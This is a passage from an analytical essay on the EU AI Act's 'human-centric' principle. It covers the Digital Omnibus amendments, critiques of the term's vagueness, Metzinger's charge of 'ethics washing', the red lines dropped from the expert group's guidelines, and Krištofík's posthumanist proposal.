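The Omnibus also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now only "take measures to support" such understanding. A new Article 4a allows more companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The supermarket could use this article to check whether the ranking disadvantages a minority, but does not have to. The article is unrelated to the best-efforts duty that Parliament had proposed under the same number.

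One change made the Act stricter by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to providers whose systems are meant to produce such material, and to those who could foresee that their systems would produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. The legislators justified the ban by citing the victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, and this is the closest the Omnibus comes to applying the human-centric idea.

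The Omnibus left the purpose clause, Article 1(1), unchanged. Its only change to Article 1 was to a line in Article 1(2), which now extends support for innovation to somewhat larger companies. The purpose clause could not have prevented the delay, since Parliament and the Council can amend any part of their own regulation.

Supporters present the Omnibus as simplification that leaves the principle intact. In its press release, Parliament promises relief for companies "while maintaining the law's main provisions", and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause. Critics saw it as a retreat as soon as the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the strategy was to "deregulate to accelerate" and that it would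 harm consumers, for example when a biased model denied them a loan. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

On recruitment, the supporters are mostly right about the text. It leaves Articles 14 and 86 unchanged, along with the main duties in Articles 10 and 26. But applicants lose more than sixteen months of protection, because the legislators postponed the cut-off for exempting older systems as well as the duties themselves. Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches its ranking software in November 2027 can therefore sell the same version to supermarkets for years without meeting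 Article 14. Applicants ranked by that software will find it hard to accept the European Parliament and Council's statement that the changes were not meant to reduce the level of protection.

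## Is the idea too vague, or centred on the wrong thing?

No article of the AI Act defines "human-centric", so people with opposed interests can each use the term to support their case. A logistics company might give its warehouse staff wristbands that warn them when they lift badly and also record every pause. The company can call the wristbands human-centric because they prevent injuries, while the staff can dispute this because the recordings show their employer how long they spend in the toilet.

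Reading all the EU's papers together only partly clarifies the idea. Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, combines the expert group's guidelines, the 2019 communication and the Act into a description of AI that obeys the law, follows ethical principles, respects fundamental rights, comes from a diverse development process, empowers citizens, is explainable and enhances people without replacing them. But the texts do not rank these items, so the company and the staff can each point to a different one.

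Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief for the German think tank cep, found the expert group's guidelines "too general and vague to be implemented directly". The guidelines call for safety in proportion to risk but set no standard for measuring it, which in their view encourages companies to play down the risks. Their best example, on "societal well-being", is software that interviews job applicants more fairly than human resources managers do but costs some of the managers their jobs. The applicants gain, but under the group's assessment list developers should also counteract job losses, and Gasparotti and Hoffmann could not tell whether well-being had gone up or down.

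Lawyers can reply that open terms are normal in law and that courts clarify their meaning over time. "Dignity" is no more precise than "human-centric", yet in its 2004 *Omega* judgment the Court of Justice allowed the city of Bonn to ban a game in which players shot at one another with laser guns, because the German authorities regarded simulated killing as an affront to human dignity. Gasparotti and Hoffmann similarly argue in the guidelines' favour that the ethical principles derive from dignity and other fundamental rights, so anyone interpreting them can draw on constitutional case law. They also call the choice of "human-centric" AI "logical", since the EU's values already place human beings at the centre.

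This answers about half the objection. The warehouse staff can rely on their rights to private life and data protection, on which courts have decided many cases, but the phrase adds nothing to those rights. Well-being and "enhance, not replace" go beyond them, and courts are unlikely to settle the meaning of either while no article enforces them.

### Can researchers test for it?

In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), who work in human-computer interaction, suggest another way to make the Act's demands precise. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about accuracy and limitations, for example, but does not specify how detailed it must be. The researchers argue that engineers cannot settle such questions by examining the software alone, because transparency and oversight depend on what the user understands.

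Their central concept is "information processing awareness", the extent to which users perceive, understand and can predict how a system handles information. To test it, one could show recruiters pairs of applications and ask which one the ranking software will place higher. If they guess no better than chance, they will probably struggle to notice the software's mistakes. Asking whether they found its explanations satisfying would reveal much less, because a lot of information may reassure people even if they never check it.

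Tests of this kind would make oversight much less vague. Someone would still have to decide how much understanding is enough, which is a legal and political choice, and Calero Valdez and colleagues acknowledge that the theories behind such tests are still in development. The tests also assess only the people who use the system. A rejected job applicant never uses it, and recruiters may fully understand a system that treats applicants badly.

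### Floridi's complaint about the word

Luciano Floridi of AI4People was also a member of the expert group, but in *The European Legislation on AI* (2021) he called the term "human-centric" anachronistic and the idea "both trivially true and dangerously ambiguous". He thought it trivially true because any technology should obviously serve humanity, and ambiguous because "human-centric" sounds like "anthropocentric", and the planet has suffered from humanity's obsession with its own importance.

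The charge of vagueness works well against the Commission's wording, since hardly anyone would argue that AI should not be "a tool for people". It works less well against the expert group's definition, which rests on the rights of each person. Software that picks out likely benefit cheats might save taxpayers a lot of money while wrongly accusing a few hundred claimants. One could say that it serves humanity on balance, but under a definition tied to individual rights, those claimants could still object. The definition therefore takes a substantive position, which people who judge policies only by their total benefits would reject.

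The second charge is about terminology more than policy. Floridi called the vision behind the Commission's 2021 proposal "sound", partly because the proposal emphasised what AI could do against pollution and climate change. He also praised it for stressing human oversight and for not treating AI systems as legal persons. Krištofík takes "anachronistic" to mean that the opposition between human and machine is out of date, but Floridi's article does not support this reading. Its stated concern is the environment, and replacing "human-centric" with another adjective would largely address that concern.

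### Ethics washing and the lost red lines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member of the expert group, made the more damaging accusation of "ethics washing", which he defined in slides for a European Parliament panel as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). He called the group's guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta also count lobbying associations as industry and reach 26 members, exactly half the group and just short of the majority that Access Now had complained of.

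The strongest evidence concerns the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw them up. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI that conceals that it is AI. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, attributed the deletion to the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

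This account comes mostly from people who lost the argument, though anyone can check that the words are missing. Industry did not prompt every cut. A section on long-term risks, such as AI that develops consciousness, was reduced to a footnote after two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to resign over it. Floridi confirms that he insisted on removing such "fanciful" passages.

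Metzinger went further in a newspaper article in April 2019. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and describes the whole story as a way of "developing future markets". Yet he considered the guidelines the best in the world. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, quotes more of the article in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019). In it, Metzinger calls the guidelines' legal basis in European fundamental values "excellent". He objected to the loss of firm prohibitions and had little quarrel with putting human rights at the centre.

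The obvious reply is that binding law followed, though this was far from certain at first. In 2020, two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission's White Paper was too vague and that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. But the AI Act later brought back some of what the group had dropped.

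| Red line proposed in the expert group | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Automated identification by face recognition | Real-time use by police in public places banned, with exceptions; most other remote identification is high-risk |
| AI that conceals what it is | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine |
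| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act excludes military uses |

A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to EUR 35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so if the guidelines were meant to replace regulation, they failed. Whether they delayed it is harder to judge. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late, and the first bans did not apply until February 2025. However, the EU seems to have moved at its ordinary pace. The Commission proposed the Act two years after the guidelines, and the legislators adopted it three years later, a year less than they had taken over the General Data Protection Regulation.

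### A law that builds a market

Binding law does not refute the claim that trustworthy AI is about developing markets. Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, searched the EU's legal database for documents that mention AI. They found an average of 3.3 a year up to 2014 and 529 in 2021. The word "market" appeared alongside AI markedly more often than "ethics". This difference proves little by itself, because EU documents on almost any subject mention the market.

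Krarup and Horst's close reading of 27 documents is more persuasive. They found that the Commission justifies market rules in ethical terms, such as prosperity and human rights, and often describes ethics in market terms, such as consent and consumer protection. Data protection, for instance, appears both as a fundamental right and as a source of the trust that a data economy needs. They therefore reject the view that ethics and the market are rival aims, since the EU uses each to justify the other.

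*European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (Paul, 2024) applies a similar argument to the prohibitions. After studying Commission documents and interviewing experts, Paul concludes that banning some uses and tightly controlling others helps the Commission create a European trademark. On this view, the bans are part of the brand, so pointing to them does not refute the charge.

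But a commercial motive does not make a rule bad. A ban on social scoring protects people whether or not it also helps companies sell software. Metzinger seems to have accepted this. In a 2021 interview with the German higher-education magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea absolutely right and treated ethically trustworthy technology as a possible selling point against the United States and China. The risk arises when protection and business interests conflict, as they did when the Digital Omnibus gave companies more time to comply and so delayed protections for job applicants.

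### Which human, and what about everything else?

Krištofík thinks the problem is more fundamental than drafting or lobbying. He draws on critical posthumanism, a school of thought that questions the sharp line between human beings and everything else. This school is not a programme for enhancing people with technology. He does not address whether AI could be conscious or have legal rights.

As Krištofík reads the EU's texts, people choose and supervise, while AI is an outside object that must be shown to be trustworthy. He considers this opposition artificial because technology is part of the environment that forms people. He cites a study by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella, who found that accountability improves when courts build AI fully into their work instead of treating it as a tool outside legal reasoning.

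He then asks who "the human" is. A person who can always choose and stay in control resembles the rational, self-sufficient individual of liberal thought, historically a man with property. John Williams, writing on autonomous weapons, observed that debates on "meaningful human control" leave out the people who live under the drones. The AI Act does not cover weapons, and its text protects more than the well-off, since it bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty. But the question is still useful for examining particular provisions. When AI ranks job applicants, Article 14 lets the recruiter override the ranking, while the applicant gets at most an explanation. Authorities that use high-risk AI on migrants must register it, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

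The third step concerns nature. In the final guidelines, the definition of human-centric AI calls for consideration of "other living beings that are part of the human ecosystem". Krištofík objects that this wording makes them matter only insofar as they sustain human beings, who alone have a "unique and inalienable moral status". One can read the phrase more generously, as saying only that people share an ecosystem with other creatures. In its 2019 communication, the Commission also asks developers to consider the impact on "other sentient beings", which is harder to fit into his account because an animal can be sentient without being useful to people. Similarly, Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, requires full regard for the welfare of animals "since animals are sentient beings". It applies to internal-market policy, the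 main basis of the AI Act.

The EU's texts rank human beings first without claiming that only they matter, but the binding rules come close to leaving out everything else. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not to the environment. If a farmer uses AI to decide how much to feed pigs and how closely to pen them, no article of the Act requires anyone to consider the pigs, although separate animal-welfare law applies to the farm. The anthropocentrism objection largely succeeds on this point, and it does not depend on a theory of the human subject.

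### What would change

Krištofík proposes an "ontocentric" foundation for the law, centred on being instead of on human beings. He takes from Floridi's earlier work on information ethics the idea that everything that exists has inherent value as part of a shared world of information. He takes from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti a picture of people as bound up with other life and with technology, and a criticism of the property-owning individual as the model for law. He insists that dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights would remain goals of the Act and would be better protected.

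If the goals stay the same, any practical difference must come from the means. Krištofík would treat oversight under Article 14 as a continuing task for everyone involved, with openness from developers, constant monitoring, and people throughout the network who understand the system. This is sensible because a single overseer often performs poorly, but the Act already requires providers to inform deployers and monitor their systems after sale. He would also have authorities track effects on society and nature, and give a voice to people the current rules overlook.

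The largest change would be to assess environmental impact from the start. Yet Parliament asked for something close to this in 2023, when it proposed that providers also assess risks to the environment under Article 9, in the same set of amendments that put "human-centric" into Article 1. A legislator can therefore reach this result without giving up the phrase, because people need a habitable planet. Krištofík's foundation would matter more where human and other interests conflict, for example when a data centre that runs medical software drains a wetland. But if everything has equal inherent value, as he presents Floridi's view, it is unclear how a court should choose, whereas the EU's ranking at least gives it a starting point.

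The alternative also carries a risk for the people the Act is meant to protect. Krištofík welcomes a more flexible framework, without "rigid oversight", that could foster innovation while still ensuring accountability, but he does not explain who would answer for a mistake once responsibility is spread across a network. A rejected applicant needs a particular person who can reverse the decision and a particular company to complain about. Floridi, whose philosophy partly underlies the alternative, was firmer when he discussed the 2021 proposal for the Act, placing responsibility for an AI system entirely with the people who design, make, sell and use it.
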